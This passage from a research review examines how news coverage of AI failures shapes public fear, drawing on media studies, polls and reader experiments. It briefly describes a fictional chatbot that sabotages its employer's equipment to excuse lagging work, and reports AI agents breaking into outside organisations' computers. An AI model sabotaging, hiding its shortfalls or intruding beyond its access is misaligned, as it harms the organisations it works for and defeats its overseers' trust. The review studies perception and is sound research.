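Allaham and colleagues studied the kinds of harm that articles described. They searched a global news index for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "predictive policing", in English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The search returned 31,252 articles from 115 outlets. A language model, GPT-4o, classified 20,935 of these as reporting some effect of AI, good or bad, and 12,385 of those as reporting negative effects. It then sorted the negative effects into seven types. The table shows the percentage of the 12,385 articles that mentioned each type. An article could mention several types, so the columns add up to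 more than 100.

| Type of risk | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
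| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The most common stories were about harm to society, such as lost jobs and inequality, and about people using AI to do harm. The differences between countries are less reliable. South Africa had only 206 articles, with more than 70 per cent from the Daily Maverick, and Israel had only 266, with more than 70 per cent from the Jerusalem Post. South Africa's high figure for social and economic harm may reflect the interests of one newsroom.

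In the United States, the researchers compared outlets by political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 per cent from left-leaning ones, and discrimination appeared in 36 and 25 per cent respectively. Social and economic harm appeared more often in left-leaning outlets, at 37 per cent compared with 26 per cent in right-leaning ones. The outlets also covered very different kinds of discrimination, with right-leaning ones accusing chatbots of bias against conservatives and left-leaning ones reporting on mortgage programs that turned down applicants of colour.

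These figures do not show which side was more hostile to AI overall. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets and attributed the difference to their greater concern that AI would magnify social bias. These findings suggest that disagreements about AI in the American press have a lot to do with fairness, which people can worry about whether or not a system is opaque.

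Allaham and colleagues retrieved only 17.5 per cent of the 178,172 articles they identified, because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. The missing articles could change the results in either direction. Newspapers funded by subscriptions may have less need for frightening headlines to attract clicks, but they may also have more money to investigate harm.

### How much coverage is about opacity or loss of control

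None of these studies counts articles about opacity separately, but the figures from Allaham and colleagues give a rough upper limit. Their category for AI system safety covers systems that nobody can interpret, systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities and ordinary unreliability. It contains 2,366 of the 31,252 articles in the sample. Even if all of them were about opacity or loss of control, the two subjects together would account for less than 8 per cent of the sample.

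The real share is probably lower, since many articles in this category must have been about plain malfunctions. Some stories about people giving up control would fall under loss of human agency instead, but adding all 1,150 articles from that category raises the upper limit only to 11 per cent. These percentages are approximate, partly because the search terms included "virtual reality", which would have brought in articles with little connection to AI and lowered the share. GPT-4o may also have missed some harms, since it found effects of AI in 67 per cent of the articles, whereas the researchers found them in 77 per cent of a random sample of 300.

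In the examples of loss-of-control coverage that Allaham and colleagues give, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI destroying humanity or taking control of civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The researchers did not report how common these examples were.

The older data are even less informative about opacity, because Fast and Horvitz did not include it in their list of concerns. Zhou and colleagues found that health coverage rarely explained how language models generate their answers. Articles without such explanations give readers little reason to worry that experts cannot trace the process, but they also leave the technology mysterious. Roe and Perkins suggested that articles explaining AI might cause apprehension by drawing attention to how hard it is to understand, but they did not test this on readers.

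A random selection of these articles would contain much more about jobs, fraud and bias than about AI systems that nobody can understand. If the press does make people fear AI because it can't be understood, it must do so through a small part of its coverage, though a few widely read stories could still have a large effect.

### Why the AI Incident Database cannot serve as a check

One way to test for exaggeration would be to compare the number of stories about AI failures with the number of failures. Using the AI Incident Database to count failures would make the comparison circular, because the database depends on news reports. Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles and other reports from it for 529 incidents between 2017 and 2023, or about five per incident.

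If AI systems failed 1,000 times every year, and journalists reported 50 of the failures in one year and 150 in the next, a database built from their articles would show failures tripling. Anyone who compared the database with news coverage would wrongly conclude that coverage had grown only as fast as the failures themselves.

Allaham and colleagues took nine of their 40 search terms from articles in the database, which may have biased their sample slightly towards the kinds of failure that journalists had already reported. An independent count of failures would need records that do not depend on news coverage, such as compulsory reports to a regulator.

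## What surveys show about public fear

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and more are uneasy now than in 2021. Surveys are less helpful for explaining why. Pollsters seldom ask whether it bothers people that nobody can explain an AI system's answers, and the most quoted series of polls began years after Tay and the Facebook bots.

### How many people are worried

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

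Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent gave the same answer in February, before AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. The similarity to AP-NORC's 64 per cent after the break-ins does not show that opinion was unchanged, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were "not sure", whereas almost all of AP-NORC's chose one of its three answers. If Pew's unsure respondents had split like the rest, its figure would have been 75 per cent, and AP-NORC's would look like a fall. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent in May with its own version of the question.

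A better comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described as little changed from March. However, people alarmed by the break-ins might not expect them to affect their own daily lives. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that answers to other questions had changed by September.

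Americans feel more negative about AI than people in most other countries. In a 37-country study by Gallup and Microsoft, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. But Gallup also found a lot of worry in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. Small differences between countries may not mean much. Lau and Nugroho acknowledged in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people in one country find easy may confuse people in another.

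Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that nervousness and excitement about AI were almost equally common, and that often the same people felt both.

### When concern rose

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By August 2023 it had risen to 52 per cent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) again found about half were more concerned, with concern rising among the young.

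Ipsos found the same pattern internationally, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the events that accompanied its release caused the shift, rather than any single AI failure. But within a few months, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, news coverage of AI rose tenfold, and well-known researchers and executives warned of human extinction.

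Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss, loss of privacy and misuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share choosing the potential fell from about 52 to 43 per cent. These figures don't show that learning about AI caused the concern, although the group's chart is headed "As Americans Learn More, They Are Growing More Concerned".

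Some measures have improved. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people worldwide who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. In the United States, Gallup found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

### Headlines and questions

In September 2026 Politico polled more than 2,000 adults. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that about two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They were estimating a probability, which people can do without feeling terrified, as many who live near a geological fault do. The figure also combines people who saw a moderate risk with the 17 per cent who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out.

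The headline of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, makes the opposite mistake by treating low priority as indifference. In this poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A voter could care a great deal about AI and still put prices and health care first. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with widespread terror.

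Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three polls within four months therefore put the share of Americans worried about extinction at 27 per cent, about 67 per cent and 73 per cent, so a journalist can accurately quote either a frightening figure or a reassuring one. The events of the summer may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more.

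Every year, Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, and ranks each item by the share who are afraid or very afraid. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the summer's break-ins.

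*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) makes a comparison that the Chapman survey does not support. The survey's list mentioned a loved one becoming seriously ill, not cancer. More importantly, it ranked fears by how many people were afraid, not by how afraid each person was. If 60 per cent were mildly afraid of AI in politics and 55 per cent dreaded a parent's death, AI would rank higher. Ashley Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

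AI may have entered the top ten partly because of new questions. The alphabetical lists in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) have only one entry under AI, about machines replacing people at work. The share afraid of this rose from 46.8 per cent in 2024 to 49.2 per cent in 2025, a difference small enough to be chance.

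### Where opacity ranks

None of these questions mentions opacity. When pollsters ask about particular dangers, they usually ask about misuse, jobs, human relationships or loss of control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 69 per cent of respondents to a May survey by Elon University expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

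Of the large recent polls, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closest to covering opacity. In it, 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and most also expected valuable unintended outcomes. But these answers are about unpredictability, which, as Tay showed, is not the same as opacity.

Open questions are a useful check on polls because few people can choose a worry that pollsters do not list. YouGov had an AI program interview Americans about their views and sort the answers by topic. Nearly a third talked about corporate responsibility, which includes transparency and the need for companies to explain what their products can and cannot do, but also the profit motive. Most of this sounds like a complaint about secrecy, not about the nature of neural networks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit,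 and Value Between Experts and Public* summarises a smaller study, in which researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 experts. Participants' ethical concerns included a lack of transparency, profit-driven development and inequality.

In the winter of 2022–23 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked roughly 4,000 people in Britain to weigh the accuracy of an AI system's decisions against having them explained. Far more wanted explanations than put accuracy first. This is good evidence that people value explanations, but someone can want a bank to explain a decision, whether a computer or a manager made it, without being afraid of either.

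Pollsters have hardly measured fear of opacity, so their results don't show that it ranks low among people's fears. It may also be part of other worries. For example, a person who wants AI to stay under human control may think that nobody can control a machine without understanding it. But nothing in the polls supports the claim that opacity is people's main fear.

### What people notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested which kinds of AI failure people recognise. They wrote 24 short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many based on news reports of real incidents, and had eight experts check which type of failure each story showed. They then randomly assigned 960 Americans to the stories. In one, Waso invents a law that lets a homeowner move a fence. In another, someone asks for fun places nearby and receives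 a real person's name, email address and phone number.

Participants were widely aware of faults they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of faults that came from the developer's earlier decisions, such as how to collect data. This suggests that people judge AI mostly by its answers. It also fits an earlier study, cited by Li and her co-authors, in which people thought most risks of chatbots were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation.

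These results make it less likely that people learn to fear AI's opacity from ordinary use. Users can see a false answer, but someone else, perhaps a journalist, would have to tell them that no one can trace how the network produced it. However, the participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they may have been more used to computers than most Americans.

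### The gap between experts and the public

*Perception Gaps* compares the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating for risk was 34.7 and the experts' was 19.3. For usefulness, the public's average was −5.2 and the experts' was 15.3.

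The public and the experts also weighed risks differently. In judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, the public gave usefulness about twice as much weight as risk, while the experts gave it about three times as much. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or that people would lose control of it, but the experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people.

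The gap of about 15 points in risk ratings is not a reliable measure of excess fear, because the experts are a doubtful standard. The researchers found them partly through their own professional contacts, and 62 of the 119 described their knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. The ratings also predate the break-ins of 2026, which might have changed the experts' minds too.

Ignorance alone does not explain public fear of AI. *Perception Gaps* cites a 2024 study in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested American adults' knowledge of AI. Just under half could accurately judge its ability to deceive people, and even fewer could judge its ability to resist being shut down. Those with high scores were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop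 advanced AI. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and decided which answers were correct, but its finding agrees with that of the 2024 study.

### Whether Tay or the Facebook story changed opinion

A researcher would need answers to the same survey question from just before and just after March 2016 or July 2017 to find an effect of the two famous stories. The Pew, Ipsos and Research!America series all start too late.

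The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys come closest to showing whether news of AI failures changed public opinion. The share of people in the European Union with a positive view of robots fell from 70 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in late 2014 and 61 per cent in March 2017. Most of this fall happened before Tay was released. Tay's release came during the 3-point fall after 2014, but so did many other events, and the wording of the question changed in 2017 from "robots" to "robots and artificial intelligence". The 2017 survey took place four months before the Facebook headlines, so it cannot show their effect.

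These figures make it unlikely that Tay had a large and lasting effect on European opinion, but they cannot rule out a small effect or one that lasted a few weeks.

### Whether people who follow the news are more afraid

If news makes people afraid, heavy news users should be more afraid than other people of the same age, education and politics. Published evidence on this is sparse and mixed. A study in Taiwan, also cited in *Perception Gaps*, found that people who followed science news had more positive views of AI. Science news is probably more favorable to AI than general news is, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of stories about AI failures.

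Comparing fear of AI among people who do and don't follow the news closely can mislead without controls for other differences, such as age. Suppose half of younger adults and 30 per cent of older adults are afraid of AI, and news has no effect on either group. Suppose also that 80 per cent of older adults follow the news closely, but only 20 per cent of younger adults do. In a sample with 100 people from each age group, 34 of the 100 close followers would be afraid (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5), compared with 46 of the other 100. News would seem to reduce fear only because the close followers are mostly older.

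The age gap in this example is realistic. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults about AI's likely effect on the country over the next ten years. The table shows the percentage in each group who expected a positive or a negative effect. The rest expected an equal mix or were not sure.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17 | 42 |
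| Do not use AI | 11 | 46 |
| Light users | 15 | 47 |
| Heavy users | 23 | 34 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 9 | 53 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 20 | 47 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 16 | 36 |
| Aged 65 and over | 21 | 32 |

Comparing people of the same age would solve the problem in the example, but researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. Anxious people may both read more bad news and fear AI more. Fear may also come first, since people already worried about AI are more likely to click on articles about it, and news apps will then show them more. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by surveying each person only once.

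### Other reasons for the rise in concern

Films and novels are a poor explanation for the sudden jump in concern in 2023, since the Terminator first appeared in 1984. Fiction may still influence how people imagine AI, and people did compare Tay with the Terminator.

Distrust of institutions has a similar weakness as an explanation. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American negativity partly to general distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged". Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, likewise told Gault that people already under stress might be more negative about AI. This could help explain why Americans are gloomier than people elsewhere, but not why their concern rose when it did, unless distrust rose at the same time.

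Personal experience of AI seems to matter, though its effect is unclear. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less negative than everyone else, and Gallup and Chapman also found that people who used AI more worried less. Diego-Rosell said that Gallup did not know whether using AI makes people comfortable or comfortable people use it more. Rainie and Anderson found that the share of adults using a chatbot each week rose from 52 per cent in early 2025 to 65 per cent in May 2026. American attitudes became no warmer over that period, which is evidence against a strong calming effect.

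Worry about work explains more, especially among young people. McClain and Park linked young adults' growing concern to jobs, and Gallup found them more sceptical about AI's effect on employment too. When YouGov asked people in May how worried they were about the jobs they and their families depended on, the answers split almost evenly between "very", "somewhat", "slightly" and "not at all". Someone whose job applications keep failing can blame AI without having read about AI failures. But people get most of what they know about other people's jobs from the news.

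By 2026, it was hardest to separate the effect of press coverage on public fear from the effects of the companies' own warnings and of real events. Shortly before Politico's poll, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to slow down. Only 26 per cent of people in the poll thought that AI leaders' warnings about human survival were a marketing stunt. People seem to believe the warnings but not trust those who give them, since 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Almost everyone heard about the warnings and the break-ins through the media, so a survey would show the same rise in fear whether journalists had exaggerated them or reported them accurately.

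## Experiments on how readers react to reported failures

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effect of a news report from the effect of other events, because researchers choose at random who reads it. Several teams have run such experiments, and in most of them reading one short text changed what people said about AI. But the texts were usually accurate reports or invented stories, so most of these experiments did not test the effect of exaggerated news, which is what critics of the press complain about.

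### Algorithmic transference

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied what people conclude about other algorithms when they read that one has failed. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people and registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

In the first experiment, people read a text based on an article in The Verge about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had reduced her hours, and half read that a person had, but the texts were otherwise identical. Those who had read about an algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The others rated how likely a person working for Kentucky was to do so.

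Two more experiments used news articles about Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, and about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan. The table shows the average ratings.

| Participants | Failure in the article | Algorithm failed | Person failed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | Universal Credit | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
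| 202 people trained or working in technology | Fraud detection | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

People infer more readily from one algorithm's failure that other algorithms will fail than they infer from one person's failure that other people will. Longoni and her co-authors called this algorithmic transference.

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. In the first experiment the difference was 0.48 and the standard deviation about 1.32, which gives 0.36. With an effect of about 0.35, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The effect is real but modest, and most of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with which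 version they read.

The comparison with a person is a little strange because, in the Universal Credit text, "a person" miscalculated benefits across Britain, which no single official could do. A reader might sensibly decide that one official's mistakes are little evidence about the next official, whereas an algorithm can process a whole country's claims.

### Why one algorithm's failure counts against the others

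The evidence suggests that ignorance about AI does not explain the effect. The technology workers showed it about as strongly as everyone else. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues gave 502 people a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, and people with high scores transferred the failure as readily as people with low ones. The test did not cover everyday experience with products such as Alexa, so some other kind of knowledge might still reduce the effect.

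The same 502 participants also rated how similar they thought the algorithms doing this kind of work were to each other, or how similar the people doing it were. The average was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Statistically, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failures, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their predictions.

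A further experiment dealt with this problem by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read that states hire different contractors, so the algorithms "share very few similarities". The expected likelihood of another failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for a person. The text came close to giving participants the answer, but the result suggests that journalists could easily give readers less reason to blame AI in general by naming the program, its supplier and the agency using it.

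Transference also disappeared when people read that the second algorithm would only assist an official, who would make the final decision. It was reliable only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology, a group that included the average participant.

In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) again found that people generalise AI errors more broadly than comparable human ones. It offers a different explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Both could be true, but they have different implications for the press. If perceived inflexibility is the reason, a follow-up article about how engineers fixed the fault might reassure readers more than a sentence about different contractors.

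The experiments by Longoni and her co-authors show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They don't show that people "overgeneralize", as the paper's subtitle says, because that would require knowing how often the second algorithm really fails. The researchers argue that government agencies buy their systems from different firms or build their own, so the systems are probably not much alike. That is reasonable for benefit calculators, but less so for chatbots, since many run on the same few language models. If one chatbot turns out to have a dangerous fault, it makes sense to suspect the others.

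The researchers also found that people who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for benefits they needed if their own state used an algorithm. Another experiment described a police department's failed attempt to monitor and prevent child abuse. Trust in a second department was 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. However, nobody in these experiments rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure, so part of the difference may come from a dislike that people already had of letting algorithms make such decisions at all.

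### From one chatbot to all AI

In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

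Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally, out of 7. The story of sabotage raised the average from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The increase was a little larger for chatbots, but the difference was not significant. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the findings on transference. One possible reason is that a personal assistant is a more believable human counterpart than an official who handles a whole state's benefits.

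In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's sabotage damaged the reputation of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not that of all humans when Ezal was human. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as an outside group whose members are all alike. A simpler explanation is that everyone has met thousands of humans, so one bad assistant should hardly change their opinion of humans in general.

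Reading about Ezal, a fictional chatbot that schemes and sabotages its employer, made people think worse of AI as a whole than reading about an uneventful day at the office did. The story resembles those that critics of the press have in mind, but since it was fictional and the comparison was with an uneventful day, the experiment shows that a report of misconduct has an effect without showing that exaggerating a real event adds to it.

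### Mistakes that no person would make

Many well-known AI failures are silly as well as harmful. The Facebook bots repeated "to me" over and over, and ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people read too much into such mistakes because they judge AI as they would judge a person.

Their reasoning works well for people. Suppose weak students get an easy question wrong 20 per cent of the time and strong students 2 per cent. Weak students are then ten times as likely to fail it. If the figures for a hard question are 90 and 60 per cent, weak students are only one and a half times as likely to fail it. So failing an easy question is much stronger evidence of low ability. This reasoning works for an AI system only if questions that are easy for people are also easier for the system.

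ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67 per cent for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though only about half as strongly as they expected this of a human. When it failed, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on problems that people find easy, but people could still judge them by human standards.

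Dreyfuss and Raux then tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real answers in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. They give the hypothetical example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Neither an answer about where to install the seat nor one about the best baby food would help, but the baby food answer would also be bizarre.

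Bizarre answers from the chatbot Dewey reduced people's estimates of its performance by 80 per cent more than understandable ones did, though most of its answers were very useful. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen bizarre answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second went on to use Dewey. These were roughly 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is unreliable.

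In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce bids more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was only about a cent, which could easily be chance.

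The bids also show little sign of panic. If people bid what the chance was worth to them, a bid of 27 cents implies that they expected to succeed 54 per cent of the time, and 21 cents implies 42 per cent. On that assumption, five times as many errors lowered the expected success rate by only 12 percentage points. But the bids also depended on how well people thought they could write instructions for the tool and how willing they were to gamble.

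*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone with this belief might hear that a chatbot cannot count letters and conclude that it cannot summarise a contract either. Losing confidence in a product is different from fearing it, though people do tend to see less useful technologies as riskier.

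Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how the way an AI is presented affects people's use of it. They asked 117 people to divide mathematics problems between humans and an AI. The AI was the better choice only for the hard problems. Some participants saw an AI with a name, which typed out its answers like a chatbot. Others saw the same system described in neutral language as a "black box". In the black-box group, 73 per cent ended up dividing the work correctly, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and fewer people gave the AI every problem. The experiment was small, covered only mathematics and offered participants only a small bonus. Still, calling the system a black box seems to have made people judge it more carefully.

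### Less outrage at a machine

People may expect more failures from algorithms and yet be less angry about them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given women's applications lower ratings, a scenario modelled on a recruitment program that Amazon abandoned. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 61.10 when the algorithm discriminated and 73.40 when the specialist did.

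The difference was not statistically significant among the researchers' first 240 participants, so they increased the sample to about 800. Adding people after a result falls just short of significance makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension publicly and found the same pattern in five other experiments. One of these, a survey of 1,503 people in Britain, found an effect size of 0.26.

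People were less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, discriminated against women in hiring, because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues worry that this could weaken collective action against discrimination. Their worry is justified, because the women lose the same jobs either way and a company could benefit from blaming its software.

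Later findings differ on how people see an algorithm's motives. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people reacted less negatively to decisions that went against them when the decisions came from AI, because they thought AI was fairer.

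Weaker outrage at an AI's failure is compatible with algorithmic transference. Anger depends largely on what people think the culprit intended, while predictions about another system depend on whether it resembles the one that failed. Both patterns appeared in the second experiment about Ezal, where participants judged the AI itself less harshly than the human but thought worse of all other AIs because of its conduct. If news readers react in the same way, a report of an AI failure would provoke less anger than a similar human scandal but more suspicion of the whole group.

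### Warnings of catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI headlines are about predictions of disaster, which in early 2023 British newspapers published far more often than reports of failures. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second split its participants equally between the United States and Britain.

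Each participant saw either five headlines with the opening lines of the articles, or no headlines. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the length of the scale and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed this correction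 because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would look true by chance even if all were false.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they seemed to lower ratings of how serious present harms are by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect was not quite significant after correction and did not appear in the third.

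In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich summarised the research under the headline *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which slightly overstates the findings, because participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally serious if they happened. Participants answered two years before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and might answer differently now.

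*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, so one danger could still distract from another there. For example, an ordinary reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with time for one AI bill may have to choose between them.

Warnings of extinction also seem to do little to move people to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with two partner organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. The organisations want to mobilise the public, so they had good reason to find out what works. But a message can frighten people without making them act, and the test does not show which theme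 frightened people most.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared an exaggerated report of an AI failure with an accurate report of the same failure. None appears to have tested whether a correction undoes the effect of a false AI story, or how long that effect lasts. Other research has looked at AI news, including a study of "temporal framing" listed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), but judging by its title, that study concerns balanced coverage.

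The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest to testing sensational headlines, but they removed most of the sensationalism. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in subject. This was sensible for their question, but it means that no participant read a tabloid version. Longoni and her co-authors also varied who had failed but not the tone.

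The Facebook story would suit the missing test. One group could read an accurate account of the bots' drift away from English, and another could read that engineers had panicked and shut the bots down. A third could read the panic version followed by a correction, and a fourth an article about something else. All four groups would answer questions about their fear of AI right after reading and again a month later. The difference between the first two groups' answers would show the effect of the exaggeration. Another version of the accurate account, saying that the engineers could not explain the drift, would test the effect of opacity.

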